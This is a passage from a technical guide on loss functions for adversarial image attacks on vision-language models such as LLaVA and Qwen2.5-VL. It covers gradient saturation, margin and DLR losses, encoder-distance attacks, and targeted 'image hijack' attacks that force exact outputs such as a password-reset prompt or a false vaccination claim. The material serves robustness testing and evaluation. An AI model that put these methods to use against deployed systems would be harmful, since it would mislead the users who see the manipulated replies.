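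With FARE, VQAv2 accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255 was 26.3% under the full attack sequence and 38.0% under the 2023 attack. A report should mention such targeted runs because the reply "Word", though wrong, would alert most users that something had failed.

### Why a confident model gives little gradient

The likelihood loss has a second problem, which comes from its gradient. Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a score $\ell_i$, called a logit, for each class or token $i$. The probabilities $q_i$ and the loss for the correct class $y$, known as the cross-entropy, are:

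$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad L = -\log q_y = -\ell_y + \log \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$$

To get the gradient, differentiate with respect to $\ell_i$. The first term gives −1 if $i$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The second gives $e^{\ell_i} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$, which is $q_i$. Therefore:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_i} = q_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y]$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the vector of class probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the model gives the correct class a probability $q_y$ of 0.999999, no entry is larger than 0.000001 in magnitude. PGD under an L∞ limit can still work with such small values because it uses only the sign of the input gradient. But if rounding makes $q_y$ exactly 1 and the other probabilities 0, both gradients are zero and PGD has no direction in which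 to change the input.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a published defence for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing all logits by 10, 100 or 1,000 restored the gradient without changing any of the classifier's decisions, and showed that the model was much less robust than it had seemed.

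The same remedy works for CLIP, whose logits are cosine similarities multiplied by up to 100. Attack code can use a smaller multiplier without changing the predicted class.

For generated text, the loss sums one such term per token, and the terms have very unequal weights. If the model gives the first reference token a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.9999, their gradient entries are −0.5 and −0.0001, so the first token has 5,000 times the weight. A model is often unsure about a token because several words would be correct there, so the solver may start by changing the wording rather than the content. Once a token's probability has dropped to 0.01, its entry is −0.99. Tokens that the attack has already made unlikely therefore get nearly the largest possible weight, although lowering their probabilities further rarely changes the output.

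Small gradients cause a different problem in attacks that penalise the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven losses for such attacks. For the one they call cross-entropy, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial image, roughly 500,000 times larger. A weight on the loss that is large enough to overcome the penalty at the start is far too large later, so the solver returns an unnecessarily large perturbation.

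Their explanation fits a loss on the target's probability $q_t$ better than the usual targeted cross-entropy loss, $-\log q_t$. When the model is confident in the original class, the formula above gives the gradient of $-\log q_t$ an entry close to −1 for the target and close to 1 for the original class. Targeted cross-entropy therefore has a strong gradient at the start, where untargeted cross-entropy has almost none. This is another reason runs towards "Maybe" can succeed after untargeted runs have stalled.

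### Margin losses and one target at a time

Carlini and Wagner's best loss compares logits rather than probabilities. For a target class $t$, it is $\max(\max_{i \ne t} \ell_i - \ell_t, \, 0)$. On handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets, this loss and cross-entropy both succeeded on every image, but this loss needed perturbations about a fifth smaller. Cross-entropy was the worst of the losses that always succeeded. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of all seven, but three others succeeded on only 44% to 74% of images.

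The untargeted version, usually called the margin loss or CW loss, is:

$$\text{CW}(x, y) = \max_{i \neq y} \ell_i - \ell_y$$

The gradient of the margin loss with respect to the logits is −1 for the correct class and 1 for the highest-scoring incorrect class, however confident the model is. The loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, so it matches the success criterion much better than cross-entropy does.

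The margin loss still grows when someone multiplies all logits by a constant, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme scale could again hide the gradient. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides by another difference of logits to prevent this. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as $\ell_{(1)}, \ell_{(2)}, \ell_{(3)}, \dots$, it is:

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{\ell_y - \max_{i \neq y} \ell_i}{\ell_{(1)} - \ell_{(3)}}$$

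For logits of 10, 7 and 4, with the first class correct, DLR is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves DLR at −0.5, but changes the margin loss from −3 to −300 and makes the cross-entropy gradient round to zero.

Croce and Hein tested the three losses on 43 classifiers trained to resist L∞ attacks. With the same solver, average accuracy under attack was 54.0% for cross-entropy, 49.5% for the margin loss and 48.5% for DLR. Testing with cross-entropy alone would therefore have overstated robustness by about five percentage points on average. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some models. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss or DLR in the same run always gave a stronger attack than using a single loss, with average gains of 1.05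 and 1.39 percentage points.

The margin loss can also lead the solver towards a class that cannot overtake the correct one. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the input is a single number that the attacker can move left or right by at most ε. Moving right brings class 1's score closer to the correct class's score but never above it, while moving left takes class 2's score above it. The margin loss rises in both directions, so a solver that starts on the right ends at the right-hand limit, where the model still classifies the input correctly. With two random starts, the attack succeeds 75% of the time.

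Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack runs once for each wrong class $t$, with the loss $\ell_t - \ell_y$, and in this example it always succeeds. For linear classifiers with an ordinary norm limit, they prove that these runs find a successful perturbation whenever one exists. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks. On a robust classifier of handwritten digits, a well-tuned ordinary PGD attack did slightly better, lowering accuracy to 88.21% against 88.36% for MultiTargeted. When there are many classes, Gowal and colleagues attack only the wrong classes with the highest logits. AutoAttack also does this, using a targeted form of DLR on nine wrong classes. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, as a minimum test for any defence.

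All these comparisons use image classifiers, so they apply most directly to CLIP. For generated text, a tester can write a margin loss for one position and allow for synonyms. If $Y$ is the set of acceptable next tokens, the loss is:

$$\max_{i \notin Y} \ell_i - \max_{i \in Y} \ell_i$$

If $Y$ contains "red", "scarlet" and "crimson", the loss becomes positive only when some other word is most likely. This is practical for one-word answers, but for a long caption the tester would have to list the acceptable words at every position, and those words depend on the ones before them.

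### Pushing the encoder's output away from its clean value

Some losses need no reference answer at all. Let $h(x)$ be the patch tokens that the vision encoder produces for an image. The attacker makes the patch tokens of the altered image as different as possible from those of the original:

$$\max_{\|\delta_x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; D\big(h(x+\delta_x), \; h(x)\big)$$

where $D$ measures how different the two outputs are. The attacker needs gradients only through the encoder, so this is a grey-box attack, and the perturbation does not depend on the prompt. It is also cheap. In the four open models that Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked, the encoder has between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters.

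This loss has a gradient problem of its own. At $\delta_x = 0$ the two outputs are identical, so the distance is at its minimum. For the squared Euclidean distance, the gradient is:

$$\nabla_{\delta_x} \|h(x+\delta_x) - h(x)\|^2 = 2 J^\top \big(h(x+\delta_x) - h(x)\big)$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$. This is exactly zero at the start, so the solver has to begin from a slightly altered image. Zini and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-6}$, which is enough for a solver that uses the sign of the gradient, provided the number format does not round the noise away. A solver that uses the gradient's actual size would hardly move at first. Their text names a sign-based method, but their printed algorithm steps by the gradient itself, so anyone repeating the attack should settle this first.

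*VEAttack* tested several versions of the loss on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

| Measure $D$ | Vectors compared | CIDEr, 2/255 | CIDEr, 4/255 | VQAv2 accuracy, 2/255 | VQAv2 accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 115.5 | 115.5 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Cosine | Patch tokens | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9% | 38.4% |
| Cosine | Patch and class tokens | 22.0 | 10.5 | 46.4% | 42.0% |
| Cosine | Class token | 43.6 | 25.5 | 56.0% | 50.0% |
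| Euclidean | Patch tokens | 46.9 | 39.6 | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| KL divergence | Patch tokens | 70.0 | 34.3 | 59.4% | 33.2% |

The class token is a poor choice for the loss because LLaVA's language model never receives it. A loss on the class token affects the answer only through the changes it happens to cause in the patch tokens. Adding this loss to the patch-token loss weakens the attack, presumably because the solver uses part of the perturbation budget to change a vector that does not reach the language model.

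Cosine was the best measure on every benchmark at both budgets, except on VQAv2 at 4/255, where the KL divergence, which compares probability distributions, reduced accuracy further. The paper nevertheless describes cosine as the strongest in every case.

The large gap between cosine and Euclidean distance must be related to the lengths of the vectors. If all vectors had length 1, the squared Euclidean distance would equal 2 − 2cos, as Schlarmann and colleagues note, and the two losses would favour the same perturbations. Otherwise, tripling a vector's length moves it by twice its original length, while turning it by a right angle moves it by only 1.41 times its length. Stretching a vector therefore increases the Euclidean loss but leaves the cosine unchanged. LLaVA's language model rescales each vector before processing it, which may cancel much of the stretching. *VEAttack* suggests instead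 that the Euclidean loss concentrates the change in a few dimensions to which the connector may be insensitive. Repeating the test with vectors scaled to length 1 would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Encoder losses against likelihood losses

*Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack on the encoder, VT-Attack, which sums three losses. The first moves each patch token away from its clean value. The second groups the clean patch tokens into clusters, which tend to match regions or objects in the picture, and moves each token away from the centre of its cluster. The third makes the class token less similar to the text embedding of the image's caption, so VT-Attack also needs a caption and a text encoder.

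The table compares these attacks with likelihood losses on the same LLaVA-1.5 model at 4/255. The VQAv2 figure for the sequence of runs comes from Schlarmann and colleagues. The other figures come from *VEAttack*, which estimated the hours for the slower attacks from smaller samples.

| Attack | Gradients through | CIDEr on COCO | TextVQA accuracy | VQAv2 accuracy | Hours for COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
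| None | – | 115.5 | 37.1% | 74.5% | – |
| Likelihood loss with APGD | Whole model | 13.1 | 8.1% | – | 25.5 |
| Sequence of runs by Schlarmann and colleagues | Whole model | 3.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.9 |
| VT-Attack | Encoder | 12.2 | 10.0% | 21.4% | 65.0 |
| VEAttack | Encoder | 7.1 | 10.1% | 38.4% | 8.5 |

VEAttack damaged captions more than the plain likelihood attack did, and took a third of the time. On VQAv2, however, it reduced the model's accuracy only to 38.4%, while the sequence of likelihood runs reduced it to zero. A tester who used only VEAttack would therefore greatly overestimate the model's robustness on VQAv2.

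*VEAttack* links its weaker results on questions to attention, the weight that the language model gives to each part of its input. On average, the output tokens gave the image tokens a weight of 0.10 when captioning and 0.08 when answering questions. This difference is small, and guessing seems a better explanation. VQAv2 contains many yes-or-no questions, and a model that cannot recognise what is in the picture will still get some of them right. An encoder loss removes information about the picture but does not stop the model from guessing correctly, whereas a likelihood loss pushes the model away from the correct answer even when it would have guessed it.

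No single encoder loss is best either. On VQAv2, VT-Attack did better than VEAttack at 4/255 but worse at 2/255 (53.6% against 42.9%), and it used 1,000 solver steps to VEAttack's 100.

Encoder losses may be least suitable for testing robust encoders, because some developers train against nearly the same loss. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE to minimise the largest distance a perturbation can create between FARE's class token and the original CLIP's class token for the clean image. LLaVA with FARE still had a CIDEr score of 48.6 under VEAttack at 8/255, but Schlarmann and colleagues' sequence of likelihood runs lowered it to 40.9 at only 4/255. With TeCoA, a robust encoder trained on class labels instead, the score was lower under VEAttack at 8/255 (25.3) than under the likelihood runs at 4/255 (35.3), though the larger budget may explain that.

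### Does moving the patch tokens change the answer?

*VEAttack* supports its approach with a mathematical argument. Suppose the connector multiplies each patch token by a matrix $W$, and let $\Delta h$ be the change in the patch tokens. Then:

$$\|\Delta h \, W\| \; \ge \; \sigma_{\min}(W) \, \|\Delta h\|$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest singular value of $W$, which is the smallest factor by which $W$ can scale a vector's length. The paper gives it as about 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5, so if the patch tokens move by a total length of 10, the input to the language model moves by at least about 5.97. The paper concludes that the perturbation can "reliably influence" the language model.

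The inequality holds for a linear connector $W$ that maps no nonzero change to zero. The original LLaVA has a linear connector, but LLaVA-1.5, the model in the ablations, has two layers with a nonlinear step between them, so one singular value can't guarantee the inequality. Other models have connectors that condense the patch tokens into fewer vectors, which may erase some changes.

Even where the bound holds, it does not guarantee a different answer, because the language model's input can change while the same words remain the most likely. Saving a photograph as a JPEG also moves the patch tokens, and the same bound applies, yet the model usually describes the photograph as before. In the ablation, the Euclidean loss did far less damage than the cosine loss, even though it maximises the Euclidean size of the change, on which the bound depends. How far the patch tokens move is evidently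 a poor guide to how much the answer changes.

A second argument is that a change made by attacking the class token has at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of an equally large direct change to the $n$ patch tokens, or 0.19 times for 256 tokens. The derivation covers one attention layer and assumes that each token attends almost equally to all the others, whereas VT-Attack builds on the opposite observation, that tokens from the same region are closely tied. The derivation also assumes that one of the layer's matrices has a norm close to 1, but the paper measures it as 1.23, which raises the 3 to about 4. The measured CIDEr scores of 10.8 and 43.6 are much better evidence for attacking the patch tokens.

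### Where in the encoder to measure the distance

Measuring the distance at the encoder's middle layers can work better than measuring it at the final output. Kim and colleagues compared layers by searching for a universal perturbation of at most 16/255. In each layer, every token has a value vector, which holds the content that the layer passes on to other tokens. A perturbation that changed the value vectors in four middle layers altered LLaVA-1.5's answer to "What is the main object in this image?" for 96.1% of images, compared with 26.9% for one that changed the final output. Without an attack, asking the question twice gave different answers for 9.4% of images.

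Including more layers made the attack weaker. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time with value vectors from the middle layers and 21.8% of the time with those from all layers. Kim and colleagues chose the layers by measuring how much each perturbation changed the language model's last hidden state. Computing the perturbation requires only the encoder, but choosing the loss required the whole model, and a description of the attacker's access should include this requirement.

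They also compared cosine distance with mean squared error, which is the squared Euclidean distance divided by the number of entries. On LLaVA-1.5, the two were about equally good at changing the main object (93.6% for cosine and 93.8% for squared error). On the multiple-choice benchmark ScienceQA, cosine succeeded 98.2% of the time and squared error 33.8%. These seem to be simply error rates. If so, the squared-error attack achieved very little, because the model gets 26.6% of the questions wrong when unattacked. On another model, InstructBLIP, cosine led by 93.7% to 85.4% on the main object but by only 54.9% to 53.8% on ScienceQA. Cosine's advantage therefore appears in two different attacks, but its size depends on the model and the task.

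In August 2026, Zini and colleagues reported untargeted success rates of 93.0% to 99.8% using mean squared error on the encoder's output. They tested four newer models, Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision. These results do not necessarily contradict *VEAttack*, which found Euclidean distance much weaker than cosine at a budget of 2/255, because Zini and colleagues' smallest budget was 0.05, or 12.75/255, more than six times as large. They used a small language model to judge whether the descriptions before and after the attack had different meanings, and the paper does not report how often that model would judge two descriptions of the same unaltered image to be different.

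Quadrupling the budget to 0.20 raised the success rate by at most about four percentage points, because the rate was already high. When nearly every attack succeeds, weak and strong losses give almost the same success rate, so comparing them requires a budget at which a substantial share of attacks still fail.

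## Losses for forcing an exact output

An attacker who wants the model to write one particular sentence needs every token of it to come out right. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of the target text $\hat{y}$:

$$L(x+\delta_x, p; \hat{y}) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(\hat{y}_t \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, \; x+\delta_x, \; p)$$

Each term uses the probability of one target token given the earlier ones. As with the untargeted loss, the attack code supplies those earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. If the model generated its own tokens instead, the code would need one forward pass per token, and picking a token at each step would block the gradient.

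Schlarmann and Hein's printed equation for their targeted attack conditions each target token on $y_{<t}$, the earlier tokens of the reference answer, apparently by mistake. If the reference is "red bus" and the target is "blue car", this would raise the probability of "car" after "red", but the attacker needs "car" after "blue". Their attack produced one target on every image at 4/255, so their code presumably conditioned on the target's earlier tokens.

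Wang and colleagues' VMA attack maximises the target's probability instead of its logarithm. The same image maximises both, but the probability can be too small for single-precision numbers to represent accurately. For example, twenty tokens with a probability of 0.01 each have a joint probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. Using the logarithm avoids this problem. The algorithm as printed also subtracts the gradient of the probability, which would make the target less likely, so a reimplementation needs to add the gradient instead.

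### Why a low loss can still fail

Many tests use greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the most likely next token. Suppose an attacker has two candidate images for a three-token target. With image A, the target tokens have probabilities of 0.45, 0.99 and 0.99, giving a loss of 0.82. With image B, they have probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, giving a loss of 1.94.

Image A has the lower loss but fails if a rival first token has a probability of 0.50. The model then writes the rival, and the two probabilities of 0.99 no longer matter because they are conditional on an opening that the model did not write. Image B succeeds if no rival token has a probability above 0.3 at any position.

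A loss below log 2 (0.693), summed over the target's tokens, guarantees success under greedy decoding. The whole target then has a probability above 0.5, so each of its tokens does too, and no other token can be more likely. Attack code often reports the average loss per token instead, which has to be below 0.23 for a three-token target and below 0.035 for a twenty-token one.

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) optimised one image on two models and tested it on a third, BLIP-2. The loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4 during the optimisation, but BLIP-2 never produced the target output.

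A successful attack can also fail later in the same run. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that with a fixed step size, the loss began to oscillate after 100 to 200 steps and the attack alternated between success and failure. The attack code should therefore test the image at intervals by letting the model generate freely, and keep an image that works rather than the last one or the one with the lowest loss.

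In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked 200 photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255 to make Qwen2.5-VL write "A coconut." (three tokens). They report that the loss can fall to near zero while the model still describes the photograph correctly.

Their own measurements contradict this. After "A", the token for "coconut" ranked 3,488th in the vocabulary for every photograph, with and without the attack. Its probability was therefore at most 1/3,488, which adds at least 8.2 to the loss, or 2.7 to the average over three tokens. They call the rank an "architectural constant" of the model, but it would be very surprising if 200 different photographs gave exactly the same rank. A measurement error seems more likely.

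They also sorted the images by the loss from an earlier stage, which attacked only the vision encoder. Of the 47 images with a low loss, 38 produced the target word and 9 did not. Their results are therefore weak evidence for a large gap. Recording every target token's probability and rank is still good practice, because the average loss alone would have hidden the problem.

### Comparing each target token with its strongest rival

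The margin loss from the previous section can be applied to each token. Let $\ell_{t,i}$ be the logit of token $i$ at position $t$, again with the target's own earlier tokens as context:

$$m_t = \max_{i \ne \hat{y}_t} \ell_{t,i} - \ell_{t,\hat{y}_t}, \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(m_t, \, -\kappa)$$

Greedy decoding produces the target if and only if every $m_t$ is negative. If the first target token beats its rivals, the model writes it, so the context assumed for the second token is the real one, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. The constant κ sets how far ahead of its rivals a target token must be before the solver stops trying to increase its lead. A positive κ leaves some room for rounding when the image is saved.

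With κ = 0, image A has a loss of log(0.50/0.45) = 0.11 and image B has a loss of 0, so the margin loss ranks them correctly.

The margin loss should have its greatest advantage on long targets. On image A, the likelihood loss already gives most of its gradient to the failing first token, with an entry of −0.55 against −0.01 for each of the others. But if a target has one failing token with probability 0.45 and twenty winning tokens with probability 0.7, each winning token still has an entry of −0.3. Together they have about eleven times the weight of the one token that needs to change. The margin loss ignores winning tokens once they are ahead by κ.

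The evidence that this helps is mixed. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested both losses on an early captioning model with 1,000 photographs. The margin loss produced the exact target caption for 95.8% of them, and the likelihood loss did about as well. With success rates this high, the comparison is weak evidence about which loss is better. *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019) found that the choice between logits and log probabilities could affect success, but so could the choice of checkpoint of the same captioning model.

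A third option is to maximise the sum of the target tokens' logits. Chen and colleagues treat this as equivalent to maximising the likelihood, but the 2019 paper points out that the two differ. The likelihood also depends on all the other logits, which change with the image. If every logit rises by 5, the sum increases but the output stays the same.

The likelihood loss can also give early tokens more weight, since the later terms matter only if the model gets the opening right. This changes which tokens the solver optimises first, but a low loss is still not a reliable sign of success. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, image A still has the lower loss (0.81 against 1.30).

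Giving more weight to the target's early tokens should help most when the rest of the target follows naturally from its opening. *GhostPrompt* (2026), which attacks through the text, relies on the model being more likely to continue in a fitting way once it has written an opening such as "I'm sorry". If the target is a string of unrelated words, its opening doesn't make the rest more likely in this way.

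### The target's length and wording

In Schlarmann and Hein's tests at 1/255, "Please reset your password" succeeded far more often (51.7%) than the false claim about vaccination (4.0%), which is twice as long, at eight words to four. If every word succeeded independently at the same rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving about 27% (0.517²). The measured 4.0% is far lower, so under this simple model, length alone does not explain the difference for the vaccination claim. Its words may be harder to produce, and they all have to share one perturbation, so a change that helps one word can hurt another.

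To reduce the effect of wording, Chen and colleagues used captions the model had written for other photographs as targets, so every target was a sentence the model could produce. This allows a fair comparison of losses, but it is weak evidence of how well they work for an attacker who wants the model to output a web address or an unusual claim.

Wang, Liu and colleagues used random lists of 20 to 100 unrelated words as targets for InternVL-2.5. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the success rate on the question used in the optimisation stayed above 90% for lists of up to 60 words, then fell gradually. A long target therefore doesn't protect against an attacker with a large budget and full access to the model. At small budgets, success depends so heavily on the target that a test should use several, state them word for word, and report the success rate for each. Comparisons between models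 should also give each target's length in tokens, because models split the same sentence differently.

### One output for any question

An attacker who does not know the question can minimise the average loss over many prompts, with the same target for each. Bailey and colleagues did this against a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, using 52,000 instructions and up to 12 hours of computing per image. The target was a sentence that sends the user to a website. On 1,000 new instructions, the output never matched the target exactly at a budget of 2/255, but it did 94% of the time at 4/255 and at least 99% of the time at 8/255 and above. These are percentages of instructions rather than of images, so they do not show how often the attack would work on a new photograph.

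The target can also depend on the prompt. In another of their tests, the model had to repeat the user's message inside a fixed template. This worked 80% of the time at 4/255 but 73% at 8/255. Every image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the solver must have failed to find a better image at the larger budget.

Wang, Liu and colleagues used at most a few questions per image and added a second loss. They had noticed that when an attacked image also worked with a new question, the target tokens kept giving more attention to the image than to the text. When it failed, this pattern broke down. Their method, Attention Hijacking, therefore rewards the pattern directly:

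$$L_{\text{total}} = L(x+\delta_x, p; \hat{y}) + \lambda \sum_{h} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\left(0, \; r - \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{image}}^{(h,t)}}{\bar{a}_{\text{text}}^{(h,t)}}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ runs over attention heads, the units in each layer that compute attention weights. The two averages are the mean weights that target token $t$ gives to an image token and to a question token. The penalty disappears once their ratio reaches $r$, which they set to 1.5. Because there are usually far more image tokens than question tokens, this threshold requires the image as a whole to get much more attention than the question. With 256 image tokens and 20 question tokens, it gets about 19 times as much.

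The experiments used five targets, from "None." to a 17-word refusal, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each image was tested with the question used in the optimisation, five rephrasings of it, and five questions about other images. An attack succeeded only if the whole output matched the target character for character. The table gives the success rates in percent for these three kinds of question, in that order.

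| Model | PGD | VMA | Attention Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2 / 52.0 / 23.8 | 98.8 / 51.2 / 8.6 | 98.0 / 86.0 / 67.4 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8 / 34.1 / 3.5 | 94.4 / 3.5 / 0.1 | 97.8 / 97.1 / 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8 / 12.2 / 1.6 | 85.6 / 15.0 / 0.3 | 88.0 / 79.0 / 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96.4 / 83.1 / 29.6 | 98.0 / 19.2 / 0.1 | 98.0 / 89.0 / 64.5 |

For every model, VMA did better than PGD on the original question but worse on unrelated questions. Testing only the original question would therefore have given the wrong ranking for an attacker who cannot predict the question.

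Attention Hijacking also uses a shrinking step size and two extra rephrasings during the optimisation. Tests on InternVL-2.5 with the target "Sorry, I cannot assist with it" measure what each part adds.

| Version | Same question | Rephrased | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Without the extra questions | 100% | 99.3% | 96.0% |
| Without the shrinking step size | 90.0% | 86.7% | 74.7% |
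| Without the attention loss | 100% | 90.7% | 14.0% |
| PGD with extra questions | 85.0% | 30.4% | 12.2% |

The attention loss accounts for nearly all the improvement on unrelated questions. On rephrased questions, most of the gain over PGD comes from the solver, since the version without the attention loss already reaches 90.7%. Optimising over more questions did not always help. With six, success on unrelated questions fell to 91.6%, probably because one perturbation had to satisfy too many prompts within 300 steps.

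It is less clear that attention to the image explains the success. Another version of the loss, which pushed all attention away from the text, succeeded on only 20.0% of unrelated questions, but it also forced attention to spread evenly over the image, which may have hurt it. Bailey and colleagues got high success on new instructions without an attention loss, so the attention loss may mainly be a less compute-intensive substitute for optimising on thousands of prompts.

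The model might also give the target output in these ablations without an attack when a question does not fit the picture. The random word lists are a better check because the model is unlikely to produce them otherwise. Attacks targeting these lists still worked with some unrelated questions, but less often as the lists got longer.

### Sampling instead of greedy decoding

Many deployed models draw each token at random. With sampling temperature $s$ (unrelated to CLIP's temperature), a token with probability $q_i$ is drawn with probability:

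$$q_i^{(s)} = \frac{q_i^{1/s}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/s}}$$

At temperature $s = 1$, the sampling probabilities are the model's own, and the chance of drawing the whole target is exactly $e^{-L}$. Lower temperatures give more probability to the most likely token, and sampling becomes greedy decoding as $s$ approaches zero.

This can reverse the ranking of the two earlier images. Suppose the rival first tokens have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.05 on image A, and 0.3 and 0.3 on image B. At the later positions, the only rival on image A has a probability of 0.01, and the rivals on image B have 0.3 and 0.1.

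| Decoding | Image A (loss 0.82) | Image B (loss 1.94) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 44% | 14% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 44% | 29% |
| Temperature 0.1 | 26% | 90% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

The likelihood loss is therefore the right choice if the tested model samples at temperature 1, and the margin loss is better suited to greedy decoding. Beam search keeps several partial texts and returns the one with the highest total probability, so the likelihood loss suits it better. A beam search that keeps two partial texts would keep both openings on image A and return the target unless another text had a probability above 0.44.

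When the model samples its output, the same image can succeed once and fail the next time, so the tester has to choose a measure of success. The average success rate over many samples suits a third-party attacker whose image a user shows to the model once, while the chance of at least one success suits an attacker who can retry. On image B at temperature 1, the average is 14%, but the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 79%.

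### Where the target has to appear

"Exact output" can mean three things, and each needs a slightly different loss.

| Criterion | What the loss covers | What the criterion also accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The output starts with the target | The target tokens | Any continuation, even one that takes the target back |
| The output contains the target | The target tokens after some opening text | A correct answer with the target added |
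| The output is the target | The target tokens and the token that ends the output | Nothing else |

The end token is easy to leave out of the loss. In Chen and colleagues' paper, the likelihood loss includes it, but the margin loss stops one token earlier, even though success requires the exact caption. The omission did little harm because their model tends to stop after one sentence. A chat model attacked with a loss that omits the end token may write the target and then go on to answer the question.

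Bailey and colleagues tested an attack that adds tokens to the prompt. It succeeded only 13.5% of the time when the whole output had to match the target, but most outputs contained the target followed by a few wrong tokens. More than half of the outputs would have counted as successes under Schlarmann and Hein's criterion, which requires only that the output contain the target.

VMA's published success rate of about 90% uses an even looser criterion, in which GPT-4o judged whether the target had manipulated the response, without requiring an exact match. This probably made little difference for LLaVA and DeepSeek-VL, since Wang, Liu and colleagues measured exact-match rates of 92% or more when they ran VMA on both. On Qwen2.5-VL, the exact-match rate ranged from 31.0% to 85.6% depending on the dataset, so the 90% figure may not hold for newer models.

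If only a few words have to appear, the loss can leave their positions open. Chen and colleagues compute each keyword's margin at every position and use the best one. Without a full target sentence, the code cannot use teacher forcing, so it feeds the model its own current caption and updates that caption every five steps. This loss could also be low when the attack had failed, because "dog" and "cat" could both come close to having the highest score at the same position, where only one of them could appear. They fixed this by blocking a keyword from any position that another keyword already held.

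### Long answers and large images

The models in these exact-output tests all answer directly. A model that first writes a long chain of reasoning $c$ makes the problem harder, because the probability of the target answer depends on every chain it might write:

$$P(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta_x, p) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x+\delta_x, p) \; P(\hat{y} \mid c, \, x+\delta_x, p)$$

Teacher forcing needs a particular $c$. The closest published loss is in *Hidden Tail* (2025), an attack that makes a model waste computation. The loss pushes the first $K$ output tokens to match the normal answer and the rest to match a target, which in that attack is one special token repeated many times. An attacker could replace the normal answer with a fixed chain of reasoning.

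But a low loss on one fixed chain means little if the model rarely writes that chain. Even if each of its 500 tokens had a probability of 0.99, the model would write the whole chain less than 1% of the time at temperature 1. It makes more sense to let the attacked model write several chains, minimise the average loss on the target after each, and replace the chains as the image changes, much as Chen and colleagues did with captions. The gradient would still leave out how the image affects which chain the model writes. The criterion should apply only to the final answer, because the user may never see a target that appears only in the reasoning.

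This loss compares only text, so it works with any number of image tokens, and large images cause fewer problems for the loss itself. By contrast, *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026), which tests attacks on Qwen3-VL, had to resize each target image to the resolution that the model's preprocessing gave the original image, so that their image tokens lined up.

The resolution still affects the test. Qwen2.5-VL turns a 448 × 448 image into 256 tokens. Doubling the width and height raises this to 1,024 and gives the attacker four times as many pixel values to change under the same L∞ limit. Some models also cut a large image into tiles and add a small overview, so one pixel can affect the language model's input through both a tile and the overview. The attack code has to compute gradients through both, and the specification should give the resolution and the number of tiles.

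## Losses for steering the meaning of an output without access to the model

Optimising an image with a likelihood loss requires the probability that the tested model gives each target token, and the gradient of that probability with respect to the image. An attacker who can only send images and read replies has neither. They could compute the loss on another model, but an image that makes one model output an exact sentence rarely has the same effect on another, as Bailey and colleagues found with BLIP-2. Most black-box attacks therefore target a chosen meaning rather than exact wording. The attacker brings the image's embedding in a surrogate model closer to the target's, and relies on the perturbation having a similar effect on the tested model's encoder.

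### Three things to match

Zhao and colleagues wrote this attack with three objectives. Let φ and ψ be the surrogate's vision and text encoders, $G(\hat{y})$ an image that a text-to-image model generates from the target text $\hat{y}$, and $z(x+\delta_x, p)$ the tested model's reply.

$$\text{Text matching:} \quad \max_{\|\delta_x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \cos\big(\varphi(x+\delta_x), \; \psi(\hat{y})\big)$$

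$$\text{Image matching:} \quad \max_{\|\delta_x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \cos\big(\varphi(x+\delta_x), \; \varphi(G(\hat{y}))\big)$$

$$\text{Reply matching:} \quad \max_{\|\delta_x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \cos\big(\psi(z(x+\delta_x, p)), \; \psi(\hat{y})\big)$$

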